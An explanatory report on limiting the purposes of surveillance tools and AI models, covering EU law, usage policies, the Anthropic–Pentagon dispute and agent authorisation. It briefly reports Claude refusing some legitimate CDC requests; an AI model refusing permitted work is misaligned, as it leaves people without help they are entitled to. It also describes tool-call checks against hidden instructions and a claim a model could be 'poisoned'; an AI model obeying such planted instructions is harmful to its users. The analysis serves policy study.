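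| Who can read the log | Justice Department reviewers, while the public gets totals | Forces whose cameras the search covered, and often the public |

Software can check that a reason field contains text, that a search term matches an approved form or that a case number exists, but not why the person wants the answer. The FBI's system blocks a search if the user says its only purpose is to find evidence of a crime. Someone who wants that evidence can select "foreign intelligence" instead. In 2021 the surveillance court said the FBI's report that it had run no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime in three months "strains credulity".

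To check the stated reason for a search, someone has to compare it with other facts. An FBI lawyer can ask what connects an American to a foreign power, and a Justice Department reviewer can later read the case file. That is how reviewers identified the 18 searches without enough evidence. Flock's network handles millions of searches a year, so checking each one this way would be very expensive. Police forces could still review a random sample and every nationwide search.

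People outside the police have used public logs to find problems that police supervisors had missed or tolerated. But publicity also gives officers a reason to write less. The deputy who typed "had an abortion" caused a national scandal, though the same search might have gone unnoticed if the reason given had been "investigation." The most useful parts of a log are therefore those the user doesn't write, such as the time, the number of cameras and how often someone has searched the same plate. The Kansas chief's 164 searches for one car would have looked odd whatever the stated reasons.

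Publishing a search log that lists license plates can expose crime victims and people under investigation. An independent auditor could see the full log while the public gets a version without plates.

Limits on what a user can access don't depend on the user's honesty, which also makes them appealing for controlling AI agents. If an Illinois police force stops sharing its cameras with Texas, a Texas deputy can't search them, no matter what reason they enter. But this also blocks a deputy looking for a kidnapped child.

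## Can the law tie a trained model to the purpose it was built for?

The law mostly can't tie a trained model to its original purpose yet. EU law limits how people may use personal data and, increasingly, AI systems. But a company can often pass a trained model to someone who will use it for a quite different purpose without breaking either set of rules. A city can stop later searches of its cameras by leaving Flock's network, but a hospital that has sold a copy of a model can't switch that copy off.

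### How a model escapes data protection law

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want to close this gap. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, imagine a university hospital that studies whether a person's voice can reveal depression. The model could end up in a hiring company as follows:

1. Psychiatric patients volunteer recordings and medical records for research that might improve treatment.
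2. The researchers anonymise the data and train a model to predict depression or anxiety from speech.
3. If nobody can recover a patient's details from the finished model's weights, the weights are not personal data, so the GDPR's purpose limit doesn't apply.
4. The hospital sells a copy to a company that assesses job applicants.
5. The company runs the model on an applicant's voice. The GDPR applies again, because the prediction is about an identifiable person, but that person had no part in the original agreement with the patients.

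The paper works through the same steps with an insurer that analyses calls to its hotline. A company already offers software to detect depressed job applicants by their voices, according to heise online's *AI models*, an interview with both scholars. The hospital could also pass on the anonymised recordings and let the buyer train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a large medical research database, which shared anonymised data with insurers.

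The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in December 2024 that regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, since some models memorise parts of their training data. The GDPR still covers a model that can reproduce a patient's records. Oddly, this means the hospital can sell the model more freely if it protects its patients' privacy better during training.

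The law arguably already covers the harmful step. A prediction that someone is depressed is health data, which the GDPR protects strictly, and rejecting a job applicant because of it may be illegal discrimination. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that the GDPR covers the prediction but doubt that this helps much, because applicants may have to consent if they want the job, violations are hard to prove, and few cases reach court. Their argument is convincing for hiring, where a rejected applicant may never learn that software analysed their voice.

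The problem extends beyond medicine. In *Purpose limitation and machine learning*, Funta and Kohlenz consider it particularly pronounced in sales, where companies hold transaction histories and loyalty programme data.

### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose one rule for models and one for datasets. The first would let people train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. The second would require anyone who trains a model to be able to prove why the data was originally collected, and to keep to that purpose even if the data is now anonymous. The hospital could share its model with another clinic, but neither could supply it to a recruiter.

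Developers would have several duties to make this enforceable:

- Before training, they would trace the data's original purpose and state a matching purpose for the model.
- They would also assess how others might use the model, including in ways they don't intend.
- If this assessment revealed high-risk uses, they would register the model in a public database.
- Anyone who later used, modified or republished the model would have to keep to its stated purpose.

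It is unclear how closely the purposes would have to match. The paper's definition requires the model to follow the purposes of the data, while the Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier project page requires only that the purposes be compatible. The difference matters because the paper criticises the GDPR's compatibility test as insubstantial. A strict match would prevent more misuse but block more harmless reuse.

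### General models, research and broad wording

Purpose limitation is hardest to apply to general-purpose models. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, argued that regulators should not apply it to them because their potential uses are unknown by definition. *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*, a consultation response from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reports that financial firms feared that fixing purposes during development would limit their choice of uses and prevent beneficial ones.

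Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that a model with many possible uses needs more public control, because its owner gains power over more people. They would require registration for exceptionally large models and for any model that someone could use for a purpose the EU classes as high-risk, such as hiring. But almost any capable language model can rank CVs, so the register would include nearly all of them without limiting their uses. The rule for datasets could instead be too restrictive. People wrote the text on the web for many different reasons, so a strict reading would forbid most language models. The proposal suits a single-purpose model, such as a depression detector, much better than a chatbot.

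Reuse also matters for research. A model that detects depression might help detect another illness, and tracing the origin of every dataset would be a burden for a small laboratory. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that their rule would help research, because patients are more likely to volunteer if they trust that an insurer won't get the results. Data protection law already gives researchers special freedoms, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want models built under those freedoms to stay in research. This is a fair bargain, though the paper doesn't measure how many patients would otherwise refuse. The rule would matter more if the EU adopts the wider research route now under negotiation, since more data would then enter research with no limit on where the resulting models could go.

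A developer could also write a purpose so broad that it excludes nothing. "Medical care" might include an insurer's wellness programme. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier see this risk in the EU's AI Act, where providers could pretend to have a harmless purpose to avoid stricter rules. They want a public authority to examine purposes in light of a model's possible uses, instead of leaving the decision to the provider alone.

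A list of banned uses may be harder to evade than a statement of permitted ones. The European Health Data Space, the EU's rules on sharing health data, combines both. In the heise online interview, Ruschemeier calls the permitted purposes very broad but welcomes the bans on using the data for insurance contracts, credit contracts and advertising. An inspector can more easily check whether an insurer used a model to set premiums than whether a project counts as "health-related research". Ruschemeier adds that it is unclear how anyone would control anonymised data once a user has passed it on.

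### What the AI Act does when a purpose changes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses and sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones, which include screening job applicants and pricing health insurance. Much depends on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", usually the company that developed it. Regulators look for this purpose in the instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documents. A company that uses the system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

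Article 25 can turn a deployer into a provider. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if a company does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a company sells voice software as a wellness app and a recruiter adapts it to screen applicants. The recruiter becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, such as managing risks, documenting the system and having its conformity with the law assessed. If the software was already a high-risk medical device, the result would be much the same, because the new purpose would count as a substantial modification.

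The original provider must give the new one technical documents, warnings about known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. With such a statement in place, the recruiter would have to prove compliance without the original provider's help, which could make the plan impractical. The statement doesn't forbid the plan under the AI Act, though it may under a contract.

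Article 25 therefore makes some repurposing more expensive but doesn't ban it. It also doesn't require the new use to be compatible with what the patients agreed to. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that the Act regulates high-risk uses but not the sale or transfer of the model. A recruiter who met every requirement could still use a model built from patients' recordings, unless another law prevented it.

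### How general-purpose models fit

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), suppliers of general-purpose systems can't avoid the high-risk rules just by leaving the purpose open. A system presented as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless its supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the product ranking job candidates. The guidelines, published in May for consultation, are not binding.

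The law is less clear about what happens when a customer ignores a genuine exclusion. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking does not change the software, and it is debatable whether that single request "modifies the intended purpose" under Article 25. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also notes that intended purposes are harder to identify for general-purpose and agentic systems.

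The AI Act places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, including technical documentation, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Act doesn't settle who is responsible when another company modifies such a model. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a test under which a modification creates a new model if it uses about a third as much computation as the original training.

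If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the modification would have to take about 10²⁴ to meet the test. Training the model further on a few thousand voice recordings would use a tiny fraction of that, yet it could turn a general assistant into a depression detector. The test measures how much computation the modification used, not what it was for. The high-risk rules could still apply to the resulting hiring tool, but the company that adapted the model would not take on a model provider's duties.

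### Which duties apply in December 2026

Article 25 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | In force since February 2025 |
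| Documentation and other duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Ban on AI-made sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, including Article 25 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

For now, the ban on inferring emotions is the part of the AI Act most likely to stop the voice-screening company. The ban covers recruitment, but depression may not count as an emotion. The company could argue that its software detects an illness, which might avoid the ban, but it would then be confirming that it processes health data.

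Older systems may escape the high-risk rules for much longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same model indefinitely without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Under a recital to the original Act, a "significant change" is equivalent to a substantial modification, which includes a new purpose, so repurposing an old system would probably end the exemption. But the article itself mentions only changes in design, so a company could contest this.

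The new ban on sexual images restricts both suppliers and users. Someone who makes such images breaks the law even if they use a tool intended for something else. A supplier breaks it if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. This approach doesn't depend on the stated purpose alone, but it works best for outputs that are almost always harmful. A supplier can't simply block predictions of depression, for example, because they may help a doctor.

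### Can a technical lock do better?

Researchers have tried to make data useless to any model except an approved one. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding noise to images. A neural network's first layer multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W. The method finds changes δ for which Wδ is close to zero in the approved model, and adds a random mixture of them to each image. Since W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ ≈ Wx, the output of the approved model's first layer barely changes. Another model has different weights, so the noise overwhelms it.

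In a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, the approved model's accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 80.2%. Other models scored about 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. The protection also survived attempts to remove the noise and to train new models on the altered images.

The result is impressive, but the lock has important limits. Whoever adds the noise needs access to the approved model's weights, and the method can't protect copies of the data already circulating. Its more fundamental limit is that it ties the data to a model rather than to a purpose. Wang and colleagues also tested it on models that answer questions about pictures, and an approved model of this kind could presumably answer improper questions as well as proper ones. A copy of the approved model retrained for another task might also get past the lock if its first layer had barely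 changed.

Other researchers try to train the model itself to resist later retraining. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in work presented in 2025 that small changes to an attack could defeat some of these defences. Leaving a subject out of the training data seems to give longer-lasting protection. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained without text on biological threats resisted later attempts to teach them the subject using up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text. But the models could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

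This could keep a model from being useful for a dangerous subject that its legitimate users don't need. But the doctor and the recruiter want the same prediction from the same kind of recording, so any change to the weights that stopped the recruiter would also make the model useless to the doctor.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can keep a model on its own servers and let others send it questions, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Published weights are ordinary files that people can copy, run offline and use to build new models, and the developer has no list of who has done so. The copies keep working even if the original download page is deleted.

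A developer can quickly lose control of a model, as Meta did with its LLaMA language model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to approved researchers under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. The licence still limited the purposes for which people could lawfully use the model, but Meta could no longer cut off anyone who broke it.

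Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would therefore regulate models before publication. If a developer's assessment revealed high-risk uses, the developer would need an authority's approval to release the model. The authority could instead require "hosted access", in which the developer keeps the weights and admits only suitable users. Hosted access is the more reliable safeguard because the developer can withdraw it, though this protection depends on the developer checking its users. It also makes independent research harder because outsiders can't freely examine or change the model. An EU approval rule would not stop Europeans from downloading weights published elsewhere.

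### Orders to delete a model

A regulator may be able to make a company delete a model it built unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has obtained several such orders through settlements. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models developed with its users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos after people deactivated their accounts. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy any algorithms built with data illegally collected from children.

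These orders are much stronger than orders to delete only the data, which could let a company keep the main benefit of breaking the rules. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, paid more than $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books and agreed to erase the pirated files, but the settlement did not require it to delete any of its models.

Regulators can also order deletion after harmful use. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years and delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms developed from them. It also had to tell third parties to delete theirs.

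The European Data Protection Board has said that national regulators may order a company to delete a model trained unlawfully on personal data if milder measures wouldn't be enough. But it also said that the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later use if the company has truly anonymised the model. Anonymising a model can therefore weaken both the purpose limit and the power to order deletion.

A deletion order works best against one company that controls every copy, and even then the regulator has to trust that no employee kept one. Model weights are as easy to copy as the Medicaid file that ICE struggled to delete. Deleting a large general-purpose model would also harm millions of customers who had done nothing wrong, so regulators may hesitate to order it.

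The hospital's model poses a different problem, because the hospital trained it lawfully and its doctors may still need it. It would make sense for a regulator to order the recruiter to delete its copy and let the hospital keep the original. But at present the regulator could do that only if the recruiter had broken the law on hiring, discrimination or applicants' data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal would make the transfer itself unlawful, so the regulator could act before the recruiter had tested anyone's voice.

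## Can an AI supplier hold its customers to agreed uses?

A supplier can enforce limits on how customers use its model if it can see what they do with it, can cut them off and is willing to lose their business. These conditions are hard to meet when the customer is a government, which works in secret and can retaliate. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain and signed contracts with rivals that accepted "any lawful use".

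### What usage policies forbid

Most AI developers publish an acceptable use policy, a list of things customers may not do with a model. The policy binds customers because it is part of the terms of service or the model's licence. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six policies banned misinformation and 26 banned harassment, but only seven mentioned surveillance and seven mentioned weapons. Anthropic's policy had 69 restrictions, while the policy of Writer, a smaller company, had 14. A customer planning a surveillance project could therefore look for a supplier that didn't explicitly ban it, though a general ban on invading privacy might still apply.

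Later policies deal with governments more directly. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bars national security and intelligence uses that the company hasn't approved. Anthropic's September 2025 policy bars customers from tracking people's location or communications without consent, but the company can make exceptions for government agencies. The published policy may therefore differ from a large customer's private contract.

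### How suppliers enforce their policies

Suppliers can train a model to refuse certain requests. They can also monitor how customers use it, suspend accounts or sue. The commercial version of Claude combines training with software that detects harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes.

Refusing requests works poorly when the same request can serve a good or a bad purpose. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the example of a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. Refusals also obstruct legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped arrange more suitable access.

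Monitoring gives the supplier more context, but customers may not want a supplier reading their work, and an intelligence agency can't allow it. The supplier can also suspend accounts quickly, without going to court. OpenAI, for example, has shut down accounts it linked to foreign influence campaigns. But a banned user can open another account or switch to another company's model.

Klyman found that suppliers rarely publish details of how they enforce their rules, so it is hard to know how strictly they do so. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but not to enforce them. Strict enforcement can lock out researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour.

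### Would a court enforce the terms?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that a court would enforce many of these terms. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A licence lets someone use a thing that the licensor has a legal right to control. For software, that right is usually copyright.
2. Copyright probably doesn't protect a model's outputs, and it may not protect the weights either, since a court could regard them as purely functional. The company may have nothing to license.
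3. The company could sue for breach of contract instead. But contract claims rest on state law, which federal copyright law sometimes overrides, and some courts won't enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright leaves free.
4. A contract binds only the people who made it. Someone who finds a model's output online has agreed to nothing.

Federal laws against hacking and breaking digital locks offer suppliers only limited help. In 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or a court order to enforce its terms, although people were openly using image generators to make sexual images of others without consent.

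The argument that courts may not enforce limits on use is strongest for licences for published weights, which the developer can't recall, and for bans on using a model's output to train a competitor. It is weaker for a negotiated contract for a hosted service. A customer's promise not to run a surveillance programme has little to do with copying, so copyright law gives a court less reason to refuse to enforce it. The supplier can also stop providing the service without first winning a lawsuit, though the customer might sue if the contract didn't allow this.

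Microsoft sued people in December 2024 who had used stolen customer keys to make harmful images with its AI service. That case relied heavily on anti-hacking laws, so it doesn't settle whether a court would enforce a usage policy against a paying customer. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. Public authorities can then act against the user, as San Francisco's city attorney did in 2024 by suing the operators of websites that made fake nude images.

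### What Anthropic and the Pentagon had agreed

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. According to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the Pentagon signed contracts in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to develop prototypes for military use.

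The terms for Claude Gov were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those bans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes them as "a purely contractual limit". Once a model was installed, the company could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included software that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything.

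The Pentagon initially accepted the limits. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the original contract had no clause allowing all lawful uses.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

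Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The government responded over the next week:

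- President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others.
- Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.
- The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its products removed within 180 days.

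Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here".

### Who should decide?

The government's main argument is democratic. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, so in Hegseth's view they should have no "veto power" over military operations. The government also worries that a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission. According to Michael, Anthropic said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its bans.

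Michael also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

Anthropic accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, made a similar argument to the appeals court. For example, US agencies can already buy large amounts of personal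 data without a warrant, and AI makes it far easier to combine this data into detailed profiles.

The democratic argument is convincing on what the military may do, but it doesn't oblige a company to help with every lawful use. If every capable supplier imposed the same ban, though, a few executives would in effect be setting defence policy, and the government would have a stronger case for overriding them. That was not the situation in 2026, when Hegseth himself said the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

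### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Risk defined by the law | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
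| Court's view of the motive | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone raising a security concern. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her final order blocks the government's measures but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

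Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the ruling by the majority in Washington, who read the other law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic may have no remote off switch, but the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever.

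Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the government's demands and being labelled a threat. Her warning seems justified, because every AI developer shapes its model through training. On the majority's reading, any of them could pose this kind of risk if it insisted on a limit the Pentagon disliked.

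On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation remains in force for now. The Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

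Other parts of the government kept working with the company. In April, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model suited to cybersecurity.

### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal for classified military work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. According to the text published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the ban also covers tracking people through personal data bought from companies, which US law often permits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the service without a further change to the contract.

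On paper, then, OpenAI also obtained a limit on surveillance. Its weak point is the word "intentionally". The government could say, for example, that it doesn't intentionally monitor the Americans whose messages it picks up under Section 702. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, thought the new wording was an improvement but said the government could "drive a truck through" that word. Brad Carson, a former senior Army official, told The Intercept (2026) that he doubted the contract really excluded the intelligence agencies. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

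OpenAI also relied more on technical enforcement than Anthropic had. AiNews describes a cloud-only deployment with several layers of safeguards, which could give the supplier more control than handing over a copy of the model would. In an internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and his claim is difficult to check because many of the contract documents released so far are heavily redacted.

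The Pentagon has also tried to weaken refusal as a safeguard. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Military users can reasonably complain when models refuse ordinary questions about weapons, but a supplier can't use refusals to enforce its usage policy if the model almost never refuses.

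In early May the Pentagon announced that seven companies had agreed to "any lawful use" on classified systems. They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to NCT, a news site citing the Guardian. The phrase adds no restriction to those already in law, and the permitted uses expand whenever Congress loosens a statute or government lawyers read one more broadly.

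Civilian agencies may follow. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a new AI contract clause. According to press reports, it would require suppliers to license their models for any lawful government purpose. The agency first allowed 14 days for comments, then extended the deadline, according to Cloud Publica, an advocacy site critical of the plan.

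### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The journalists relied on leaked documents and interviews with people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. A review the company had published that May found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken the company's terms or used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza.

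Microsoft then opened a second review, in which it examined its own business records, such as accounts and staff emails. It did not read the unit's stored data, because it had promised customers privacy. The business records supported parts of the reporting, including the military's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

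Microsoft could do this because the unit was using its servers. The company continued its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision may have disrupted the unit's analysis for a while, but it probably didn't end the surveillance.

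Microsoft's limit still had some effect, since a powerful customer lost services it had been using. But the company acted only after press coverage and staff protests. Some of the evidence was already in its records, but the earlier review had missed it or failed to see what it meant.

### When can a supplier enforce a limit?

| | Anthropic and the Pentagon | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|
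| Could the supplier see the use? | No | Only billing, storage and its own staff's messages |
| Could it switch the service off? | No, but it could withhold new versions | Yes |
| Was it willing to lose the customer? | Yes | Partly, as it kept the ministry's other business |
| Could the customer go elsewhere? | Yes, to at least seven suppliers | Reportedly yes, to Amazon |

Anthropic was willing to lose the business but had almost no other means of enforcement. If the Pentagon had signed the contract and then ignored the bans, the company might never have found out. Its main leverage was the Pentagon's eventual need for a newer model, and that may not last. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, reports that the Pentagon wants the legal rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems with or without the contractor's help.

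Refusing was also potentially expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the value of its $200 million contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. A smaller supplier might not survive comparable losses, and even a large one has to explain them to its investors.

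Limits are easier to enforce on ordinary customers. A supplier that hosts the model can see how a small company uses it, unless the supplier has agreed not to look, and can cut the company off without losing much revenue. Usage policies therefore probably restrain individuals and small businesses much more than the large institutions that could do the most harm.

A supplier can also drop its own limits. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, and Google abandoned a pledge against weapons and some kinds of surveillance in February 2025. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers before refusing to loosen them further. The people a policy protects usually have no say in such changes, because they aren't parties to the contract. If Anthropic had dropped its ban on mass surveillance in February, the Americans it was meant to protect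 could not have sued to keep it.

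## How can an AI agent's tools be limited to one task?

An organisation that runs its own AI agent can limit it more precisely than the model's supplier can. The agent reads data and acts only through its tools, so the organisation can put software between the model and the tools to check every call. These checks stop a new use that needs different data, actions or recipients, but not one that needs the same calls as the original task. Since 2025 researchers have built several such systems, mostly to resist outsiders who hide instructions in emails or web pages, whereas repurposing usually starts with the agent's owner.

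### How an agent gets access

An agent usually works on behalf of someone who already has an account. Suppose a receptionist at a medical clinic wants an assistant to manage the appointments calendar. If the receptionist gives it a password, the assistant can do everything the receptionist can. A widely used protocol called OAuth avoids this:

1. The assistant sends the receptionist to the login page of an authorisation server.
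2. The receptionist logs in there and approves certain permission scopes, such as "read calendar".
3. The authorisation server gives the assistant a token that carries those scopes and usually expires soon.
4. When the model wants to use the calendar, the assistant sends the request and the token to the calendar's server.
5. That server checks that the token is genuine, still valid and broad enough for the request.

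Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. The July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires authorisation servers to use OAuth 2.1. Each access token works with only one tool server, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), so a token for a calendar server does not work on a pharmacy's server. But the protocol's *Authorization* rules make authorisation optional, so a developer can connect a tool without it.

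An agent may also need more access partway through a task. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that under the July version, software asking for an extra scope should keep the scopes it requested earlier. This prevents long tasks from breaking, but permissions tend to accumulate as a result.

### Which agent did it, and for whom?

Servers often can't tell an agent from its user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes impersonation, in which the agent appears to be the user, from delegation, in which the access token names both. If someone opens 400 patient records, a delegation token shows whether it was the receptionist or the AI assistant.

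Permission is harder to trace when it passes through a chain of agents. The clinic's assistant might ask a second agent to find a free slot, and that agent might ask a third to contact a specialist's office. *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every server along such a chain trace the permission back to a person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, so that users could delegate authority to agents through tokens.

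The US standards agency, NIST, is working on the problem too. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out ideas for a project on agent identity. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of them and is still collecting feedback, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

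Better identity standards would help an investigator find out who used an agent, but not why. A complete chain of tokens might show only that the clinic's manager, an authorised user, asked for a list of patients.

### Scopes, and tokens that carry their own limits

Permission scopes are often too broad to enforce least privilege. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who lets an assistant send one approved summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a token with a general permission to send email. If the assistant tries to send the summary to Bob, the mail server correctly finds the token valid and delivers the email, because the token doesn't include the limit on recipients.

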